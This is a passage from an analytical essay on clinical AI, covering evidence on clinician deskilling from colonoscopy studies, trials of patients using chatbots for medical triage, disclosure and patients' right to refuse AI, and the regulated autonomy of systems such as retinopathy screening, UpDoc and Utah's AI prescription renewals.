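Both bodies represent physicians, whose income and standing depend on the answer. That interest is a reason to ask which of the five responsibilities require a physician, though it doesn't make the bodies wrong, just as the Khoslas' investments don't make the JAMA article wrong. Clinical judgement has the strongest case for requiring one, at least while treatment decisions still need someone who can weigh the medicine and the patient's wishes together. The case for human connection is weaker. Jolene Ackerson of the consultancy Optum Advisory, who defends human accountability in Advisory Board's article, recalls acting on instinct in intensive care when all the data showed a patient was unchanged, and being right each time. She may not remember the occasions when her instinct was wrong. She was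 also working as a physician assistant, so even her best cases support keeping an experienced clinician at the bedside, not necessarily a doctor.

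## Skill: what long reliance does to clinicians' abilities

In the examples so far, a clinician who is right in 800 of 1,000 cases stays that good. But she may get worse after five years of working with an accurate program.

Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability through regular use of AI. At the eye clinic, this would be a doctor who used to spot faint bleeds and no longer can. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits a 2025 Lancet article by Berzin and Topol with listing deskilling alongside two other risks, never-skilling and mis-skilling. Never-skilling is failing to acquire an ability because AI does the work people would learn it from, as with a trainee who arrived after the program and never learned to spot faint bleeds. Mis-skilling is learning a wrong habit from AI's mistakes. For example, a doctor might learn from the program to call dust on the lens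 a bleed, and do so even when the program is off.

These problems show up differently and need different remedies. Deskilling is a decline from a clinician's own earlier performance, and *AI as Teammate* (2026) argues that its remedy, restoring the practice that AI displaced, is the simplest in principle. A trainee has no earlier record, so a hospital would have to compare her with people who trained without AI. Practice alone won't help someone who has learned a wrong habit, because she will keep repeating the mistake.

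### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen during the procedure.

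Four Polish centres introduced such a tool at the end of 2021, as part of a trial in which the AI was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after, 1,443 in total. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

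| | Before the tool arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The last column is puzzling because, even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than before they had it. Using the tool may have made them so much less careful that its help couldn't make up the difference, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

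A before-and-after comparison can't show which of these explanations is right, because anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The researchers adjusted for what they knew about the patients, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for about 40 percent of the later group. Busier doctors may also have inspected the bowel more quickly, and the researchers had no record of how long they took. If detection had also fallen at similar centres without the tool, AI would be an unlikely cause, but the study had no such centres for comparison.

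The fall was also largest at the centre where detection had started highest, from 39.7 to 27.6 percent. Excluding that centre, the overall rate fell from 24.7 to 20.2 percent. A centre that has had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, with or without AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. One is that adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced adenomas did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. This objection is weaker than it looks, because both measures make a drop harder to detect. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportional drop as in the detection rate, but the measure varies more from patient to patient. The first period had only about 50 advanced adenomas, too few to reveal a drop of that size.

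Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. On average, each had done only about 39 of the AI-assisted procedures in the table, plus some in a run-in period that the researchers left out. It would be surprising if that erased an ability built up over 27 years. They may have looked less carefully once they were used to seeing marks on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and focused. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when the AI was on, and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support. Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News that the result points to "a genuine change in behavior". While it lasts, a lapse of attention harms patients as much as a loss of skill, but it should be much quicker to reverse.

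### The Norwegian study

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study and seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which doesn't require laboratory results.

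| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Neither group's detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced group seems to have kept part of its gain, but three of its seven doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and the remaining gain nearly disappears when the analysis adjusts for which doctor did each procedure.

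For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a final detection rate of about 23 to 31 percent. A six-point fall like the Polish one is therefore unlikely, but the study could have missed a three-point fall. By a rough calculation that ignores differences between doctors, the study had about a 90 percent chance of detecting a six-point fall in the experienced group and a 60 percent chance in the other group. The Polish study had about a 75 percent chance of detecting a six-point fall and only a 25 percent chance of detecting a three-point one. In a study of that size, an observed fall has to reach about 4.5 points to be statistically significant, so if the true fall was three points, any significant estimate would have exaggerated it. A true fall of two to five points would fit both studies.

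Another difference is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also did about 181 procedures each with AI, far more than the Poles, so if AI caused a lasting loss of skill, the loss should have been greater in Norway. Together, the results fit a temporary lapse of attention, or a change in the Polish patients, better than a lasting loss of skill.

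The Norwegian result is only partly reassuring, though. AI did not improve the experienced doctors' detection, perhaps because they ignored it, in which case it would not have weakened their skills. The less experienced doctors gained practice over the average of 17 months between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The researchers also didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, so they could not have seen a decline in finding them.

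Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a comment on that study, calls this a reassuring signal, but three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then measure everyone's unaided detection.

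### The argument from preserved skill

Uncertain evidence can still justify precautions if the possible harm is serious. The ethical argument for preserving skill runs as follows:

1. Relying on AI is safe only if people can notice its errors and do the work when it fails.
2. People keep those abilities by using them.
3. Clinicians who rely on AI use them less.
4. Therefore, reliance that helps patients now may make care less safe later.

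Suppose a clinician who is right in 800 of 1,000 cases reviews an AI that is right in 900. In an earlier example, she kept 70 percent of her correct answers when the AI was wrong and accepted 80 percent of its good advice, which brought the total to 920 correct answers. Now suppose she is right in only 700 cases but treats disagreements as before. She catches 49 of the AI's errors instead of 56, and overturns 54 of its correct answers instead of 36. The total falls to 895, which is five fewer than the AI gets alone, whereas her review previously added 20.

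That loss is real, but it doesn't show that the clinic was wrong to rely on the AI. If the clinic dropped her review, it would get 900 of 1,000 right, which is still 100 more than she managed alone at her best. Emanuel and his co-authors therefore treat deskilling as a reason to let AI work alone. Breakdowns would lower that number only slightly. If the software is down one day in 100 and she gets 700 of 1,000 right on those days, the clinic still averages 898.

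The argument is stronger for failures that nobody notices. If a new camera causes the program to miss more disease, a skilled doctor may notice, but a deskilled one probably won't. The clinic could have eye specialists check a sample of photographs, but only as long as some specialists can still read them unaided. Those specialists also supply the reference standard for testing the next program. One clinic can let its doctors' skill fade at little risk because other clinics have kept theirs, but if every clinic does the same, nobody will be able to check whether the programs are right. So the medical profession has a strong reason to preserve the skill in some people, and a much weaker reason to demand it of every doctor.

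### When a skill can lapse

A common reply is that medicine has given up skills before and patients were no worse off. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying about younger colleagues who had trained in laparoscopic surgery, which uses a camera and small cuts. "They don't know how to open the abdomen," he thought, and he wondered how they would deal with complications. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, the technology lets surgeons handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

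The example works because surgeons became able to treat the new method's complications with the method itself. The younger surgeons also operated every day, so they were replacing one manual skill with another. AI may offer neither advantage. If a colonoscopy program fails to mark a polyp, the only safeguard is a doctor who can spot it. Chehade's worry was also reasonable at the time, because until the technology improved, a patient who needed open surgery depended on a surgeon who had learned it.

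AI is also often compared to calculators. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) recall in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* that people in the 1960s feared calculators would ruin pupils' mathematics. The fears proved unfounded, partly because schools kept teaching the core skills. But calculators hardly ever get a sum wrong, and Ong and colleagues report concern that AI is moving into judgement and interpretation, which are central to a doctor's expertise.

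*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* suggests that a doctor's competence may shift from memorising facts to checking AI output. That is possible when checking takes a different skill from doing the work. For example, a doctor can compare a drug dose with the published limits without being able to calculate the dose in her head. But checking that a photograph shows no bleed takes the same ability to recognise bleeds as reading it in the first place.

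The reply therefore holds if the tool's failures are rare and obvious, if people can correct them without the old skill, or if the patient can safely wait for someone who still has it. A routine retinal photograph can usually wait a day for the software to work again, but a patient with sepsis can't wait that long, so an emergency doctor should still be able to recognise it unaided.

### Trainees

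Chehade's younger colleagues had at least learned another way to operate, but a trainee who learns with AI from the start might never learn to work without it. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) argues that trainees develop judgement by working through increasingly difficult cases under supervision, and that they may miss this practice if AI keeps supplying the answers.

Most trials can't test what long reliance on AI does to clinicians' abilities. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools randomised trials and finds that trainees detect more adenomas while using AI. None of the trials tested the trainees afterwards without AI, so they don't show whether it helps trainees learn.

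A few small studies suggest that AI can help doctors learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six doctors in Kraków and found that those who had trained with AI had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies. With so few doctors, one talented trainee could account for the difference. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomised study of 12 trainee radiologists learning to classify breast ultrasound images. After training, the average score was 52 for those who had studied with AI, 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who had studied alone.

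Ong and colleagues discuss two larger studies of medical students. In a randomised trial by Teng and colleagues, 111 students answered 25 exam questions with correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Correct explanations did not improve their diagnoses, and misleading ones made them worse. However, the students made those errors while using the AI, and mis-skilling would mean repeating them later without it. Xin and colleagues surveyed 372 senior students who used AI under supervision during a year on the wards. Greater use was associated with a better understanding of AI, which was associated with better critical thinking. But the students rated themselves, and people can easily think their reasoning has improved when it hasn't.

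Experiments outside medicine have more often included a later test without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school pupils with unrestricted AI did better on practice problems, but once the AI was removed, they did worse than pupils who had never had it. A version designed to guide pupils largely prevented this harm. In a 2026 trial by Shen and Tamkin, programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar set of tools. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that encouraged people to do more of the thinking themselves. Those who received it did about as well on a later unaided test as people who had worked without AI. These results suggest that good design can prevent AI from harming learning, but they do not yet show that people learn more with AI than without it.

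Another approach is to have trainees spend part of their training working without AI. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that hospitals should perhaps restrict access to AI until a trainee has basic competence, and should keep monitoring skills afterwards. *AI In Dental Education* holds that the most direct protection against never-skilling and mis-skilling is being able to check an AI's output against clinical evidence, guidelines and one's own reasoning. Students can only do that if they have learned to reason without the AI. For qualified clinicians, Cognitive World's *Deskilling Healthcare* (2025) proposes regular training in making decisions without AI, though nobody has established how often they would need it.

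Past cases with known answers are the safest material for this practice, because mistakes on them can't harm a patient. Colonoscopy is harder to practise that way, since trainees also have to learn to steer the camera and search behind folds. In the Norwegian study, the less experienced doctors found a polyp in nearly eight more patients per 100 with the AI on, so switching it off for practice could leave some patients worse off. A trainee could instead inspect each stretch of bowel unaided and then look again with the AI on. She would get the practice and the patient would still benefit from the AI, but the procedure would take longer.

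## Patients: relying on AI directly and having a say in its use

Patients may use AI themselves or have it used in their care. A man with a sudden headache may describe it to a chatbot and decide from the answer whether to go to hospital. No clinician is involved, so he decides how far to rely on the system. His doctor may also use AI in his care, possibly without his knowing. The clinic has then already decided how far to rely on it, which leaves open whether it should tell him and whether he may refuse.

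### The Oxford trial

One in six American adults consults a chatbot about health at least once a month, according to survey evidence cited by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. To find out whether this helps, they randomly assigned 1,298 adults in Britain to four groups between August and October 2024. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

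Participants imagined being the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student who develops a severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors had listed the possible diagnoses, and naming any one of these counted as correct. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

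| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The participants' own answers were much worse. Whichever model they used, fewer than 34.5 percent named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2 percent chose the right level of care. The control group, who mostly used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's, chose the right level of care about as often but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If about a third of the chatbot users named one, a little under half of the control group did.

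Information went missing at two points, starting with participants' descriptions of their symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and in nine of those the participant never added to it. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two people whose scenario described bleeding around the brain sent GPT-4o very similar messages, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. That person got advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

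Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, hardly better than if they had picked at random. They didn't seem to notice this. Those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

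### Whether the participants were a fair test

Emanuel and Baker-Butler, in the reply that Wachter published, call this "just a bad study". They object that the participants had to describe someone else's symptoms. A participant who read that the patient had the worst headache of his life might tell the AI only that the patient had a bad headache. Someone actually in that much pain would say so, and would repeat it when the AI asked.

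That is a fair criticism of how the trial measured the first loss, but it applies less to the second, which was larger. The models' success at naming a relevant condition fell by about 26 percentage points when participants described the symptoms. Participants' own answers then included a relevant condition roughly 35 points less often than the models' answers had. Relaying someone else's symptoms doesn't explain why a person would leave out a correct answer on the screen. Lack of effort might, since the researchers paid each participant £2.25 to think about an imaginary illness. A real patient would have more reason to take care, but might also be frightened or hoping it was nothing.

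The scenarios also made symptoms easier to describe in one respect, because they set them out in plain words. In the headache scenario, the important detail was the sudden onset. A real patient would know that his headache had started suddenly but might not know to mention it.

The control group worked from the same scenarios and did at least as well without a chatbot. Having to relay the scenario to a chatbot may be a greater handicap, because someone reading a web page can compare it with every detail of the scenario, but nobody has tested this. The objection is therefore a reason to distrust the exact figures, but it gives little reason to reject the main finding that most people whose chatbot could have given them the answer did not end up with it.

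That finding is about general-purpose chatbots from 2024, which mostly answered what people asked. Emanuel and Baker-Butler defend systems that question the patient, as AMIE did with actors playing patients. Wachter had cited the Oxford trial against them, but he agrees that AI should question patients. He told Health Populi that a doctor whose patient has a headache asks about fever, a stiff neck and sensitivity to bright light before suggesting a cause, and that a blank chat box doesn't give patients what they need.

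The trial also casts doubt on the common practice of testing such systems with simulated patients. Bean and colleagues repeated the trial with a language model playing the patient, a method much like the one MIRA's makers used. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time. Their performance on a scenario only weakly predicted how often people chose the right level of care, and it did not predict how often people named a relevant condition.

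### Newer chatbots and real patients

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent study of its safety. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave the chatbot 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, and compared its advice with the judgement of three physicians. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, it did well on moderately urgent cases. But it underestimated the urgency of 52 percent of emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 65 percent of non-urgent cases.

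*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the test resembled an exam. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters and state its confidence as a number after a single message, without asking questions. This is a good reason not to treat 52 percent as the failure rate in ordinary use, where a good system would ask questions. But the cases also contained a clinician's full description of the problem, which is more than many of the Oxford participants gave their chatbots, so the rate in ordinary use could be lower or higher.

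The best evidence from real patients comes from a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital that also supplied the records for the o1 and MIRA studies. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults described their own symptoms to a version of AMIE built on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked questions, gave each patient a summary to correct, and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician.

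The final diagnosis, taken from the patient's record eight weeks later, was on AMIE's list in 90 percent of cases and among its first three suggestions in 75 percent. This suggests that a system which asks questions can get the information it needs from real patients, as Emanuel and Baker-Butler claim. However, the comparable Oxford figure is the roughly 69 percent of conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition, because it also measures what the AI suggested. The Boston study did not test what patients would have concluded or done by themselves, the stage at which the Oxford participants' results fell most.

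Graders rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians' without knowing which were which, although the clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had received AMIE's suggested diagnoses before the visit, so their diagnoses were not independent of AMIE's.

The study also differed greatly from care by AI alone. Clinic staff had already excluded emergencies, and the researchers excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies. A physician watched every conversation, ready to interrupt, and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. No conversation had to be stopped for safety, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about three in 100.

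### How a patient's reliance differs from a clinician's

A clinician who doubts a program's answer can usually check it by examining the photograph or the patient, but most patients cannot. In *AI* (2026), an interview published by the American health policy organisation KFF, Wachter says that when a chatbot gives him three possible diagnoses, he can see that two are clever and the third is crazy. A patient may be unable to tell, and may also not know whether a drug company has paid to influence the answer.

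Patients do know far more about their own lives. The man with cancer in the earlier example knows how much he dreads being ill, and a patient with a rash knows he has started using a new soap. But as Wachter told Health Populi, a patient may have a hundred facts about himself without knowing which one matters.

This makes it harder to apply the rule of following whichever source is more accurate. A chatbot's accuracy depends partly on what the patient types, whereas the eye-screening program analyzes the same photograph whoever uses it, so its accuracy doesn't depend on the doctor's skill. A chatbot's score of 95 percent on complete written cases is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy for a patient who may leave out the decisive symptom.

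Wachter suggests asking two chatbots and comparing their answers. That could expose an error that only one of them makes. It won't help if the patient leaves the same symptom out of both descriptions, and the chatbots' agreement may then falsely reassure him. A needless appointment usually does less harm than a missed illness, so patients could be quicker to accept a chatbot's warnings than its reassurance, at least about severe or sudden symptoms. But if everyone did this with a chatbot that raises too many alarms, clinics would fill with people who didn't need to be there.

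Asking AI to explain a condition is safer than asking it to diagnose one. In *Humans for technique, chatbots for understanding*, Lantos describes asking ChatGPT for an optimistic and then a pessimistic account of his prognosis after a monitor recorded a dangerous heart rhythm. According to the first, many such patients live for decades with treatment. According to the second, his chance of surviving ten years was well below average. He found both honest, and he could question ChatGPT about them for as long as he liked. He was unusually well placed to do this because he was a physician who could ask for studies and judge them, and he had already seen several cardiologists.

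### AI compared with no care

One argument for letting people rely on AI is that many patients have no cardiologist to consult. Wachter calls it a mistake to compare AI with perfect care. He told KFF that finding a primary care doctor in San Francisco is nearly impossible, and that a therapist there charges $300 an hour, while a chatbot costs about $20 a month. Hiring more doctors may not be enough. Wachter told Health Populi about a study that found a primary care doctor would need 27 hours a day just to give all the recommended preventive care.

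The argument's premise is that AI adds to the care people get without replacing any of it. Suppose 1,000 people fall ill and 100 of them need treatment this week. A doctor would recognise 90 of those 100, and an AI service would recognise 60. Only 300 of the 1,000 can see a doctor promptly, including 30 of the 100 who need treatment.

| | People whose need someone recognises |
|---|---|
| 300 see a doctor, 700 get no care | 27 |
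| 300 see a doctor, 700 use AI | 69 |
| All 1,000 use AI | 60 |

If the 700 would otherwise have had no care, AI does a great deal of good here even though it is much less accurate than a doctor. But if 50 of the 70 who need treatment would have gone to an emergency department, doctors there would have recognised 45. AI recognises 42 of the 70, so the group is slightly worse off if people trust it and stay away from the emergency department.

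People without a doctor can also use the internet. The Oxford control group is a good model of that alternative, and the people given chatbots did no better. The access argument is sound in principle, but its supporters need to show that a given system helps the people who will use it more than a search engine and a good public website would.

### AI as the cheaper tier

Critics of AI-only care worry about the situation in the last row of the table. The 300 people who used to see a doctor are worse off there than in the second row, because AI recognises only 18 of the 30 among them who need treatment. An insurer might still prefer that arrangement because it is cheaper.

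Wachter, whose book *A Giant Leap* discusses how AI will change medicine, thinks a division like this is a reasonable guess about the future. In Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), he describes a basic level of care, like a coach seat on a plane, in which AI handles vaccinations and many chronic diseases. It would be safe and convenient but impersonal, and people who could afford to would pay extra for a human. He sees nothing very wrong with this, because people with poor insurance often can't see a doctor now, and those who pay more might get more attention but "maybe no greater clinical outcomes".

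The legal scholar Frank Pasquale is more worried. In Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, he points out that insurance now gives many Americans access to radiologists who can deal with difficult images. He imagines insurers luring people into plans that offer older medicine at the lower prices of the past, and expects purely automated diagnosis to reach the lower tiers of coverage first.

Wachter compares AI with the little care some people now get, while Pasquale compares it with the care others could lose. Both could be right, because the same service may help an uninsured man and harm a woman whose employer switches her to a cheaper plan. A regulator could respect both concerns by allowing AI-only care where people lack a doctor, and requiring insurers that want to use it elsewhere to show that patients do as well with it as with a doctor.

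Wachter's defence also depends on the two tiers having similar outcomes. If they do, the rich are paying for company and reassurance, which is easier to accept. If AI alone is better than doctors, as Emanuel and his co-authors expect for some tasks, people might pay extra for worse care. But there is little evidence about the patients most likely to end up in the cheaper tier. The Boston study accepted only people who already had a clinician at the practice, whose main language was English and who could use a computer rather than a phone. In earlier simulations, AMIE did worse with patients who had low English literacy. A service could match doctors in trials like this one and still fail the people the access argument is about.

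### Telling patients that a clinician used AI

Patients usually have no part in a clinician's decision to use AI. The argument for telling them is that they can't ask about the system, seek another opinion or refuse it if they don't know it is being used. Patients are entitled to information that could reasonably affect their choices, and some would choose differently if they knew that a program had cleared their scan. As noted earlier, the American College of Physicians advises telling patients where possible.

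Telling patients about every AI tool would be difficult because there will be so many. Wachter told KFF that hospitals will have hundreds. He asks his patients' permission before an AI scribe records the conversation, which takes a moment. If he had to describe every program used on their records, patients would soon stop listening and miss the important cases. Doctors also don't tell patients which textbook they consulted. It is sensible to tell patients about a system when a decision depends heavily on it. The eye clinic should tell a patient if no doctor will look at his photograph, or if the doctor almost always follows the program, but it need not tell him that software scheduled his appointment.

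Telling patients that AI was used can reduce their trust in the advice they receive. Reis, Reis and Kunde reported in 2024 that people rated the same medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed AI had helped to produce it, even if they believed a doctor was also involved. They were also less willing to follow it. A patient who rejects good advice because AI helped to produce it may come to harm.

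That is a poor reason for secrecy, since a patient who later discovers the AI may trust the clinic even less. Clinics would do better to tell patients more than the bare fact that AI was used. A patient told only that a computer read their photograph may become suspicious. Adding, for example, that the program misses 10 cases in 100 and the doctor misses 20 would help the patient judge whether to worry. The figures may not settle the matter, though, because statements about accuracy had only a modest effect in the speed-dating experiments described earlier.

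Experience with AI may change patients' attitudes more than labels do. The patients in the Boston study knew they were talking to AI, and their general attitudes towards it improved after the conversation. But they had volunteered, a physician had discussed the conversation with them before they answered the questionnaire, and there was no comparison group. They might have been less pleased if they had learned only afterwards that AI had helped to diagnose them.

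### Refusing

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should have a right to withdraw from diagnosis and treatment planning by AI, not just to know about it. They gave three reasons. Physicians help patients form and act on their own values, and AI might disrupt this. AI systems may be biased and are often opaque. Patients may also have rational concerns about AI's future effects on healthcare and society, even if it would serve them well today.

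The first reason applies more to choosing a treatment than to reading a photograph. The second describes a real danger, but refusing AI gives patients little protection from it. The Black patients whom the American cost algorithm passed over, for example, could not have known to refuse it.

The third reason is the most unusual because the patient's own health is not at stake. Someone might refuse the eye-screening program because he fears that doctors will lose the skill to read photographs, and his refusal would give the doctor some practice. The argument from preserved skill gives his fear some support.

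The chance of worse care doesn't by itself override a patient's right to refuse AI. At the eye clinic, a patient who insists on the doctor raises his risk of a missed disease from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. Competent adults may refuse treatment that would save their lives, and this risk is much smaller. Because the risk is still higher than with the AI, the doctor should tell him the figures before he decides.

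A stronger objection is that refusal can burden other people. Unlike a patient who refuses an operation and asks for nothing in its place, a patient who refuses the program still wants somebody to read his photograph, which takes a doctor's time from other patients. The size of the burden depends on how many refuse. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, from about 2,000 readings per 1,000 women to about 1,120. If 100 of every 1,000 women chose two radiologists and no AI, the total would rise to about 1,208, which most screening programmes could absorb. If 500 did, it would rise to about 1,560, eliminating half the saving.

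A patient's right to refuse AI seems reasonable while few patients refuse and the clinic still has doctors who can do the work unaided. The right becomes expensive to honor if many do, and impossible if no doctor has kept the skill. A clinic could limit the cost by making patients who refuse wait longer or by charging them for the doctor's time, but charging would mean only better-off patients could refuse.

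## Autonomy: which clinical tasks AI may be allowed to perform alone

Patients have the most reason to want a right to refuse AI when no clinician will review its result. A few systems already operate without that review, and regulators are deciding which others may.

### Degrees of autonomy

A clinical system's autonomy is how far it can act without a person. It depends on who sets the system's goal, who can stop it and who reviews its output. The eye-screening program is equally accurate whether it sends its results to the doctor or straight to patients, but it has more autonomy if it writes to patients. Systems now in use differ most in who reviews them, which gives a convenient scale:

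| Degree of autonomy | What the clinician does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Decides, taking the system's answer into account | A language model that suggests diagnoses |
| Action after approval | Approves each output before it takes effect | Utah's AI prescription renewals at present |
| Action with full review afterwards | Checks every case soon after the system has acted | The next phase planned in Utah |
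| Action with sampled review | Checks some of the cases | The last phase planned in Utah |
| Action without routine review | Sets limits beforehand, or takes over cases the system refers | Retinopathy screening, UpDoc, automated insulin pumps |

A system can be highly autonomous and still decide very little. The software in one FDA-cleared insulin pump "independently determines and commands" doses, using readings from a glucose sensor. But people chose the software's goal, the wearer can take the pump off, and the pump only delivers insulin.

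### Screening for diabetic retinopathy

The best-known precedent is IDx-DR, a program the FDA authorised in April 2018 to check photographs of the eye for diabetic damage to the retina, without a doctor having to interpret them. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the result is either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to repeat the test in 12 months.

The evidence came from a trial of 900 people at ten primary care sites, published by Abràmoff and colleagues in 2018. The program detected about 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and cleared about 90 percent of the others. Both figures exceeded the minimums the investigators had set in advance. The reference standard was a specialist reading centre's grading of more detailed images than the program had.

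A patient sees a specialist if the photographs are too poor to read or if the program wrongly flags disease, though in the second case the appointment is needless. The program misses one in eight patients who have the disease, and they are less well protected because they have no reason to seek a second opinion. Next year's test is a fairly good safeguard for them, since the disease usually advances slowly, but only if they come back. The program also checks for nothing else, while a specialist might notice glaucoma. There is still a good case for using it, because many people with diabetes don't have their eyes examined every year.

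### UpDoc's insulin instructions

UpDoc's errors could be more immediately dangerous, because too much insulin can kill. But according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. She also sets out what should happen when blood sugar is too high or too low. The software applies her rule to the patient's readings.

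Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes an app in which a language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The language model therefore can't invent a dose. But if it misheard a reading, or the patient reported the wrong one, the algorithm would use the wrong reading to calculate the dose. The app can also accept readings directly from a glucose meter, which avoids this problem.

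The best clinical evidence for this kind of system is the 2023 voice-based insulin trial by Nayak and colleagues, which Emanuel and his co-authors cite. The trial had 32 participants and lasted eight weeks. The median time to the best dose was 15 days with AI and more than 56 days without it, so most of the comparison group had not reached their best dose when the trial ended. An effect that large is plausible, because software can adjust a dose every few days while patients in ordinary care wait to hear from the clinic. But 32 people are far too few to show how often such a system would cause dangerously low blood sugar.

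The FDA's summary cites no clinical trial and lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The agency cleared UpDoc because it was substantially equivalent to an older product, d-Nav, and because the company supplied software documentation and usability tests. The agency also approved in advance several kinds of change that could let UpDoc do much more than it did when it was cleared, such as raising the maximum dose a clinician can set or adding instructions for insulin at meals. The company must test each change and keep the dosing algorithm fixed.

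### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further than the FDA by waiving its own rules so that AI can renew prescriptions. In a pilot that the state announced in January 2026, a patient asks a system made by Doctronic to renew one of about 190 drugs. The AI checks the earlier prescription and asks about side effects and changes in health. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Each renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

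Before the pilot, Doctronic told the state that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) adds that the AI matched the physicians' diagnosis in only four out of five. The gap suggests that matching a treatment plan was fairly easy, perhaps because many urgent-care complaints get similar treatment whatever their cause. The study also didn't test prescription renewal, which mainly requires noticing when a patient should no longer be taking the drug.

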